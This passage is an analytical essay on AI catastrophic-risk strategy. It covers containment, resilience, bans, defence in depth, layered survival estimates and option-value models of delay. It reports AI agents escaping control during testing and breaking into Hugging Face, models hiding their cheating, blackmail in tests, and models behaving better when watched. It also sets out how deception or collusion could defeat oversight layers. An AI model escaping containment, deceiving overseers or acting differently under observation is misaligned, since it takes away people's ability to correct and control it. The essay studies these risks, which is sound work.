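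Better containment is a real correction as long as people can fix it after each escape. It is much less reassuring for a system that could do irreversible harm during its first escape. The two hours in September did no lasting damage that anyone has reported, but only because of how that agent used the time.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of agents escaping before the July attack, which he calls the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth first. Missing or ignoring such signs would be worse than what Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers at least analysed each damaged O-ring. No court has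 ruled on the allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the company has worked openly to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major developer has found.

We can't tell which reading is right from the number of incidents. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had reported only 27 cases publicly. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But companies that start searching their old records will find more incidents even if their agents are behaving no worse. Repeating one test on successive models would be more informative. Cross cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised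 action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If that rate fell for more capable models under the same conditions, and not because the models recognised the test, Barak would have better evidence of correction.

So far the record supports Barak's claim that people will notice failures more strongly than his claim that they will fix the causes. Even the evidence on noticing is limited, because these agents acted at once to complete a task. Catching them is little evidence that people would catch a system that waits before acting. OpenAI says it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear. This may be sensible planning, but people could also come to accept escapes as a normal part of development, as NASA did with damaged O-rings.

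### The doomed climber

If a much larger failure is coming anyway, fixing the small ones might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones. Their argument about AI has four premises:

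1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they delay it.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

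Together these claims imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a surgeon's instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, but preventing one AI failure may allow developers to build a more powerful system before the next failure.

Suppose the damage a failure would cause grows by 20% a year. With a 50% chance of failure each year, the first failure comes after two years on average, and its expected damage is 1.25 times that of a failure in the first year. Safety measures that cut the yearly chance to 20% would delay the first failure to five years on average, but would also raise its expected damage to five times that of a first-year failure.

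But this counts only the first failure. If development continues after each failure, the expected damage in every year is 60% lower with the safety measures. The argument works only if an early failure stops development, or at least slows it considerably.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They reply that the AI case is less certain, because losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Making AI look safe could also attract money and bring the final disaster closer. They concede that the overall effect is hard to judge.

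Near-miss research gives reason to doubt that small failures provide that protection. People often treat a lucky escape as a success, and OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause began. None of the 2026 incidents came close to 10,000 deaths, though, so they don't show how people would respond to a failure of that size. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether only a severe fall would teach the climber anything, in which case a larger first failure might be useful. They answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a severe first failure would end climbing for good.

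A more direct reply is that failure isn't certain. As with any series of risks, people could avoid failure altogether if safety improved quickly enough. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will, because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if AI helped improve safety as fast as it became more dangerous, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain. People might also stop building more powerful systems, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues leave for further work.

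People could also try to limit the damage from a fall, for example by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures like this, such as antiviral drugs against a virus an AI might release. They doubt that such measures could contain the worst disasters, because undoing widespread damage requires far more precision than causing it. But they say handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, since the climber could use them to avoid falling and could also grab them on the way down.

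The argument is strongest against measures that remove the visible signs of a fault but leave its cause, such as the training that led OpenAI's model to stop mentioning its cheating. These measures let developers build more capable systems without knowing how unsafe those systems are. The argument is much weaker against monitoring that reveals faults early, provided developers are willing to stop when they find one they can't fix.

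## The case for reducing risk step by step

Jogging raises a person's risk of a heart attack during the run, but people who jog regularly have a lower risk overall. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used this example in *Searching for Safety* (1988) to argue that danger and safety often come from the same activity, so people who avoid an activity because of its danger also lose its protection.

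Wildavsky contrasted trial and error, in which people try something new, look for harm and correct what they find, with "trial without error", in which they may try it only after someone has guaranteed that it will do no harm. He thought that demanding such guarantees would stop nearly every trial, because nobody knows all the effects of a new thing in advance, and would leave people with older dangers that the new thing might have reduced. He preferred to build resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear, except where people understand a danger well enough to prevent it.

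This argument assumes that people survive their errors and notice them in time. Anyone who applies it to AI has to explain why that will be true of AI failures.

### Learning from each system

OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers could only practise for that moment, by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they looked. OpenAI says this is why it at first held back GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

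OpenAI learns from each release how people use and misuse a system, and everyone else gets time to adapt. The company doesn't claim that this will always be enough. It calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones, and lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible failures. If a model became too risky to release, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, test it in a secure setting or release only products that the model had helped to develop. These precautions are sensible, but they would also limit what the company could learn from public use of its most dangerous systems.

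MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives one author's views rather than the organisation's, objects that "continuous" progress can be fast. Forecasters call progress continuous if it follows the trend they would have drawn from past data, and that trend can be very steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the world of the 1500s. The response takes this to mean centuries of change within a few years, though OpenAI says only that the change will start within a few years.

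The objection still matters, because developers can learn from one system only if they have time to study it before they build the next. Suppose they need a year to understand a new kind of failure, and they build a new system every four months. By the time they understood a failure in one system, they would have built three more.

In its reply, MIRI also accuses OpenAI of using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to carry on. It quotes a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and a 1997 Mobil advertisement that said science would probably know more about global warming within a decade. MIRI argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that might well kill everyone just to find out whether it does. The comparison with tobacco is a little unfair, since OpenAI names the dangers itself and says it tries to act before they appear. But the comparison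 also understates the danger, since people survived to learn from the harm cigarettes did, and an AI disaster might leave no survivors.

OpenAI hopes that smarter AI will help to align superintelligence, though it admits this is unproven. But AI capable enough to solve alignment may already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows which ability will come first, or by how long. If AI becomes a useful alignment researcher long before it becomes dangerous, developers can take the remaining steps with its help. If it becomes dangerous first, they will have to pass that point without its help.

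In its reply, MIRI concludes that the company building such a system must show that the system won't kill everyone. Wildavsky might have called this a demand for trial without error. But showing this need not mean guaranteeing it, since regulators ask the makers of drugs and aircraft for evidence without expecting certainty.

### Resilience and "normal" technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position close to Wildavsky's. They distinguish resilience from nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments might do this by requiring licences, restricting computer chip exports or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

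Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where harm would occur. If someone asks an AI system to write a persuasive email, for example, the system can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. These defences would also give some protection against a misaligned AI that attacked people's computers.

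Nonproliferation, by contrast, depends entirely on keeping AI scarce. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that has relied on scarcity may have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't delay access for long. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and they think AI has no equivalent.

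Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. The internet made new attacks possible, and for a short time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, though these failures were recoverable. People responded by paying researchers to report weaknesses, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that governments might have reduced the harm.

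Advocates of reducing risk step by step distrust policies that depend on one catastrophic scenario, for several reasons. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes and no precise model to work from, and their estimates of the probability often differ by orders of magnitude. A democratic state also needs to justify restrictions on freedom to people who reasonably reject the forecast. And a policy against one danger can make another worse. For example, putting AI under the control of a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also give those companies more power over everyone else.

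Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But unlike observing an asteroid, building more capable AI to learn whether it is dangerous might bring the danger closer. Without reliable probabilities, it is also as hard to show that the risk is acceptable as to show that it isn't.

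They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this account. OpenAI did stop its agents and change its defences. But the agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and nobody had decided to trust them with access to it.

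Resilience can make fewer unrecoverable failures possible, though it can't help after one happens. An AI that could take over a poorly defended world might fail against a well-defended one. Even someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has good reason to strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers also make sense on either view.

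Other measures to increase resilience are harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the cautious release of open models, which lets more people study and use AI for defence, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from how they expect. But a government couldn't easily reverse the release of an open model, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it.

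Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to pass laws, spend money and work together, which the American government isn't known for doing well. They think this is partly why restrictions on a few companies look attractive. They propose improving ordinary government, which would be worthwhile anyway but may take too long to keep up with AI.

The two sides disagree about how much time there is because their forecasts differ. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the "normal technology" framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. He doesn't think any single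 laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But his condition implies that the case for relying on gradual adaptation would be much weaker if such a discontinuity occurred.

### Does one-shot reasoning prove too much?

If people had to avoid every act that might turn out to be their last, they could hardly do anything, including drink bottled water. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give a similar example. A colleague brings home-made cookies to the office. This is probably kindness, but it could also be a plot to poison everyone, and one could argue that most of the possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. People eat the cookies anyway, because they have no specific evidence of a plot. Barnett and colleagues think the suspicion that friendly AI systems are hiding deadly motives is just as weak. (They founded Mechanize,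 an AI company, and write that their critics expect its work to destroy the world.)

The cookie example is a good objection to arguments that rest only on the size and permanence of the harm. But people trust the cookies because they know a lot about colleagues and cookies, and almost nobody has ever been poisoned this way. They have no such record for AI that could take over. There is also some evidence specific to AI, since models in the anti-scheming experiments behaved better when they thought someone was testing them. People might reasonably be more wary of a colleague's cookies if that colleague were noticeably kinder whenever the manager was watching.

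Like the commenter on Harms's essay, Barnett and colleagues compare AI to genetically engineered humans, who would become powerful only gradually and so give people time to notice problems. The change would be gradual largely because human generations are long. Ten generations of 25 years each would take 250 years, while AI companies release several new models a year. The comparison supports gradual development when each stage lasts long enough for people to respond.

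Their other example is Microsoft, which no one could switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time at a similar level of power, where it could resist control in some situations but people could still correct it. Barnett and colleagues are right that there is a wide range between helplessness and a decisive strategic advantage. But Microsoft depends on employees, customers and courts, most of whom would refuse to help it kill people. An equally powerful AI system might not need people's help, so its failures could be harder to contain.

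### Can anyone test the argument for doom?

Barnett and colleagues' strongest objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested. They ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems, rather than demanding an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They complain that its defenders have found it compatible with whatever weaker systems do.

The book's online supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AI has "alien" drives. They include blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are rare and recognisably human. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because companies train their models to sound friendly.

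Anyone who counts misbehaviour of this sort as evidence that AI has alien drives must accept that its absence would have been evidence against that theory, though the two can differ in strength. Suppose the misbehaviour has a 90% chance of appearing if AI has alien drives and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Seeing it favours alien drives by 1.5 to one. Not seeing it would have favoured the opposite by four to one, since the chances of a clean record are 10% and 40%.

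One commenter on the essay defended theoretical argument, saying that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so the theory would lead people to expect a lack of examples now. They also complained that when researchers do produce deceptive behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint is fair, because little short of a disaster could change the mind of a critic who rejects theory for lacking experiments and experiments for being unrealistic. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

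Barnett and colleagues propose their own standard, which is that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing AI systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks. This is a useful guide to the next model, but it would miss any danger that first appears in a more powerful one, as happened with the bomb in the Castle Bravo test.

Their best evidence is the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and the models became far better at following instructions without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. This shows that iteration works on faults that people notice and survive, but it doesn't test the prediction that people will still be able to correct much more capable systems. That prediction is as much a claim about the future as Yudkowsky and Soares's.

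One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI. Such a bet could show who predicts progress better, but nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone. People who disagree about that risk have to test narrower predictions, such as whether alignment methods keep working as models become more capable.

### Is a global ban also a single try?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Critics can use the argument about untested plans against this proposal. No government has ever enforced such a ban, and the ban would have to work in every country that could build a dangerous system.

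In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe how hard it would be to ban AI development internationally. Countries would first have to agree that AI threatens everyone, then give up its benefits while worrying that their rivals might not. A ban on systems stronger than today's would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, and a ban on all machine learning would mean giving up far more. But the philosophers also see some promising precedents, including the agreements against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning, and some promise in proposals to monitor the special chips that large models need.

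A ban might not last for thousands of years. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting thirty years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. It might therefore be a good way to gain time for alignment research but a poor permanent solution.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks a badly designed ban could make things worse. If it stopped the leading companies while others caught up, more competitors would be in the race when the ban ended. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related criticism, that enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper.

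These are real drawbacks, but a failed ban usually wouldn't be an unrecoverable failure. If a treaty broke down before anyone had built a dangerous system, governments could negotiate another. They could also introduce a ban in stages, perhaps by tracking chips first and limiting the largest training runs later, and improve each stage as they learned. The exception is a ban that fails because someone secretly builds a superintelligence. People would then face the same critical try as without the ban, perhaps with a less careful developer and fewer defences. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to strengthen other defences at the same time.

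### Whether modest measures add up

MacAskill, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book unfavourably, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high. He gave 1% to 40% as an example of that range, and has put his own estimate between 1% and 10%. He recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, because many technical and political measures would each help a little and some would be easy. These include ways to slow AI progress when AI begins to speed up its own development. He also thinks talk of a total ban puts people off. He once tried to persuade a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that foolish.

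In the discussion that followed, one commenter asked how these small measures would together delay AGI by several decades or lead to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. The commenter thought that if the danger is as great as the book claims, MacAskill should also propose a plan large enough to deal with it.

Suppose each measure removes a tenth of whatever risk remains:

| Risk at the start | Risk after 10 measures | Risk after 30 measures |
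|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.21% |

On this assumption, modest measures are worth most to the pessimist. Ten of them would reduce a 90% risk by 59 percentage points and a 5% risk by only about three. The pessimist would still face a terrible risk, but a high starting risk alone is no reason to think the measures are useless.

The commenter's objection is stronger if safety has a threshold below which partial progress doesn't help. For example, if alignment requires several decades of research, measures that gain five years may change nothing.

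But people don't know how wide the river is. If every width up to 100 metres is equally likely, each extra ten metres of bridge adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting across. For someone who is sure the river is at least 90 metres wide, the first 90 metres of bridge add nothing to that chance. MacAskill made essentially this reply when a critic said the book's view was only that present work is insufficient. He asked how anyone could be so confident of that, especially if AI systems can help with the research and people can gain time by keeping them under control.

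Some measures also work against each other, so people can't simply add up their benefits. A safeguard that prevents a survivable accident may also prevent the ban that the accident would have prompted, much as chalk would give the doomed climber a worse fall. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one has obvious benefits and may barely change the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to use accidents and near accidents to build support for a ban, which people could do while still trying to prevent accidents.

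Even supporters of the kitchen-sink approach can disagree about whether a measure helps or harms. MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that faster AI progress now would be good, partly because it would make society take the problem seriously sooner. Someone who wants more time for alignment research would see faster progress as a setback.

### Safeguards that fail together

**Defence in depth** means using several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. OpenAI lists it among its principles and points to its use in aviation and nuclear power. If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five will fail in only one in 100,000 cases.

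Now suppose a single cause, with a 5% chance of occurring, would defeat all five safeguards. It might be a false assumption behind all of them, or an AI capable enough to get around each one. Each safeguard could still fail only 10% of the time overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But all five would fail together about 5% of the time, 5,000 times as often as before.

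Adding five more safeguards with the same weakness would leave the risk at 5%, but adding one that the shared cause couldn't affect would halve the risk, even if it failed half the time. So once people have a few good safeguards, they may gain more from a mediocre one that works differently than from another good one of the same kind.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far alignment techniques share weaknesses. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

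- Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety, which may include a less capable product.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- AI starts to deceive its developers early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- A model learns good behaviour in training but applies it dangerously elsewhere.

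They judged from theory and earlier research whether each condition could defeat each technique:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI | 6 |
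| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

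Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the techniques that fit most easily into current training, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look more robust, but they would probably produce less capable systems or cost much more, so competing companies have little reason to adopt them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might adopt them. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only one of the seven conditions could make both fail.

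If good behaviour doesn't transfer from training, every technique except Scientist AI could fail. The change in conditions that Yudkowsky expects could therefore defeat many layers of protection at once. A developer with six safeguards that all depend on good transfer would be much less safe than one with six safeguards that fail independently.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the counts are not probabilities. A condition counts against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, even if the technique would usually survive it. Some entries are debatable. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, though their discussion says it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which are the layers that advocates of resilience most want to strengthen. These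 layers don't depend on training an AI to behave well, so they might fail at different times.

### Multiplying survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues apply the idea of layers to humanity's chances as a whole. They describe four "survival stories". In the first, scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In the others, humanity bans it, or people build it but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any system that would. If these are the only ways to survive, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. (They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction.)

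They estimate the chance that each story fails, assuming that the earlier ones have already failed, and multiply the results. The table shows the chance that each story succeeds for five imaginary people:

| Person | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
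| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.) Fairly ordinary disagreements about each story can therefore lead to very large ones about the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties facing each story rule out the strong optimist's figures, and that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the first two stories an 80% chance between them must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working for the total risk to be no higher than 5%.

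The method supports improving every layer. If the moderate optimist could raise the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 75%, the total risk would halve, even with the other three layers unchanged.

But the multiplication is correct only if each estimate accounts for the earlier failures, which is easy to forget. If alignment has failed because the AI is good at deceiving people, oversight is probably less likely to work. If the moderate optimist therefore lowered the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 20%, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

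The total also depends on how many layers people divide the problem into. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance of failing will get a risk of 25% with two layers, 6.25% with four and 1.6% with six. Careful estimates wouldn't change like this, because dividing one layer into two doesn't make anyone safer. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book multiplied the probabilities of five stages and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. That result may be reasonable, but nearly anyone could reach a low number by listing enough ways for things to go right.

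Cappelen and colleagues raise a further problem with improving safety step by step. If developers had a system under perfect control, they could probably make it much more powerful by giving up a little of that control, and competition would tempt them to do so. A better safeguard might then mainly allow them to build a more dangerous system. Safety improvements would reduce the risk only if developers also decided how much power was enough for the time being.

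## When it pays to wait before an irreversible step

A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it builds the dam now, no later government can restore the valley as it was. So even when the dam looks slightly better on present estimates, the government may do better to wait until it knows more about what the valley is worth.

Economists worked out the argument for waiting in two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The extra value of waiting, called quasi-option value, is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD explains that it arises only when people are uncertain, the step is irreversible, and delay gives them a chance to learn. The argument applies even to someone who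 isn't especially cautious and cares only about the average result.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer could launch an AI system today. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and brings a gain of 1, and a 20% chance that it is unsafe and causes a loss of *L*. The developer could also wait, which would use up a tenth of the gain but reveal whether the system is safe. The expected values are:

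- Launching now: 0.8 − 0.2*L*
- Waiting: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, because the developer then launches only if the system is safe

If the loss is recoverable and small, say 0.1, launching now is better, with an expected value of 0.78 compared with 0.72 for waiting. If the loss is 10, waiting is better, because its expected value is still 0.72 while that of launching now falls to −1.2.

The 1974 argument changes the decision in the cases in between. With a loss of 2, launching now has an expected value of 0.4, so a simple cost-benefit comparison would favor it. But waiting has an expected value of 0.72. A developer who launches now gives up the option to back out later, so launching now is better only if its expected value also makes up for losing that option. In this example, that requires *L* to be below 0.4.

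Waiting is less useful when it teaches less. Suppose it exposes an unsafe system only some of the time, though it never raises a false alarm. A developer who finds no problem must then decide whether to launch:

| Chance that waiting exposes an unsafe system | Value of waiting, loss of 0.1 | Value of waiting, loss of 2 | Value of waiting, loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
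| 80% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0 |
| *Launching now instead* | 0.78 | 0.40 | −1.2 |

With a loss of 2, waiting is worthwhile only if it exposes more than a fifth of unsafe systems. The zeros for a loss of 10 mark cases where the developer shouldn't launch even after a clean result, because the remaining danger is too great.

A developer who can wait repeatedly may do better. If the loss is 10, and each round of waiting exposes half of the remaining unsafe systems and reduces the remaining gain by a tenth, the best plan is to wait five rounds, which is worth 0.41. A sixth round would reduce the expected gain by more than it reduced the expected loss.

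Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the option value of waiting before an irreversible step can't exceed the value of the information itself. He added that some of the theory's conclusions change when people can take a partial step instead of choosing all or nothing. AI developers can often do this by releasing a system to a few users or allowing it in only some industries.

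### Learning from time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back. The paper's example is schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after finding that students learn less.

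Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, as in the earlier calculation about ten safe years of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

They also find that if a disaster would do a lot of damage, a faster-improving technology usually calls for slower adoption. One reason is that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. The other is that when future output is worth more in total, a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. Suppose people discount future output by 5% a year. If output grows by 1% a year, a year's delay loses about 4% of the total value of future output, but if output grows by 4%, the delay loses only about 1%. This assumes that the technology keeps improving while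 people wait to use it.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector. If governments can't set such taxes, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The case for delay here depends on the assumption that people learn about a technology's harms at the same rate however little they use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so it is zero if nobody uses AI.

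The table applies his model to an AI that brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. (The figures come from maximising the payoff Gans describes, since some formulas printed in his draft contain algebra errors.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if use teaches nothing | If use teaches and people can reverse it | If use teaches but people can't reverse it |
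|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | All | All | All |
| 30% | All | All | 59% |
| 35% | None | All | 46% |
| 45% | None | All | None |
| 60% | None | None | None |

If there is a 45% chance that the technology is harmful, people expect to lose from the first period of use. They should still adopt it everywhere if they can reverse the decision, because they will find out whether it is harmful and can then keep the benefits or stop. If they can't reverse the decision, they shouldn't adopt it at all. At a 35% chance of harm, even irreversible adoption is worthwhile, but only in part of the economy.

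Gans's argument is strong for many ordinary harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. A longer pause would teach people little about them. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small experiments, which could reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

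The argument is much weaker for a takeover. In Gans's model, a harmful first period is always followed by a second in which people can use what they learned, even when they can't undo the adoption. A takeover would leave no such period. Gans says that worries about catastrophe mostly concern artificial general intelligence, not the AI in use when he wrote. But waiting wouldn't help much either if nobody could learn whether a system was dangerous without giving it the chance to take over. That case is in the bottom rows of the first table, where a severe enough loss means not launching at all.

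Besides laboratory research and market use, people can learn about a system by building it and studying it before release. How much they learn depends on how well the findings hold after release. This testing isn't entirely safe, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### How much risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who must choose how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. According to a summary in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

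A simpler one-off gamble shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their annual income, and AI could make everyone ten times richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should accept up to a 28% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the limit is 13%. For a thousandfold increase in income, the limits are 54% and 14%. The second limit barely rises because wellbeing has a ceiling when each doubling adds half as much as the last, so no increase in income could justify a risk much above 14%.

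Jones found that if AI also reduces death from other causes, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk, because a person with plenty of money may still want many more years to enjoy it.

### The case against waiting

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The patient might die during the operation but would eventually die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

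His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

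These limits don't mean that people should launch at a 97% risk if they could wait and make it safer. The next table shows some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
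| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Safety research lowers the remaining risk by a proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth, it is 18% after a year, but 2.5% of the people in the model die during that year, so there is little to gain from waiting longer. Waiting is pointless when safety research is very slow, and can be short when it is very fast.

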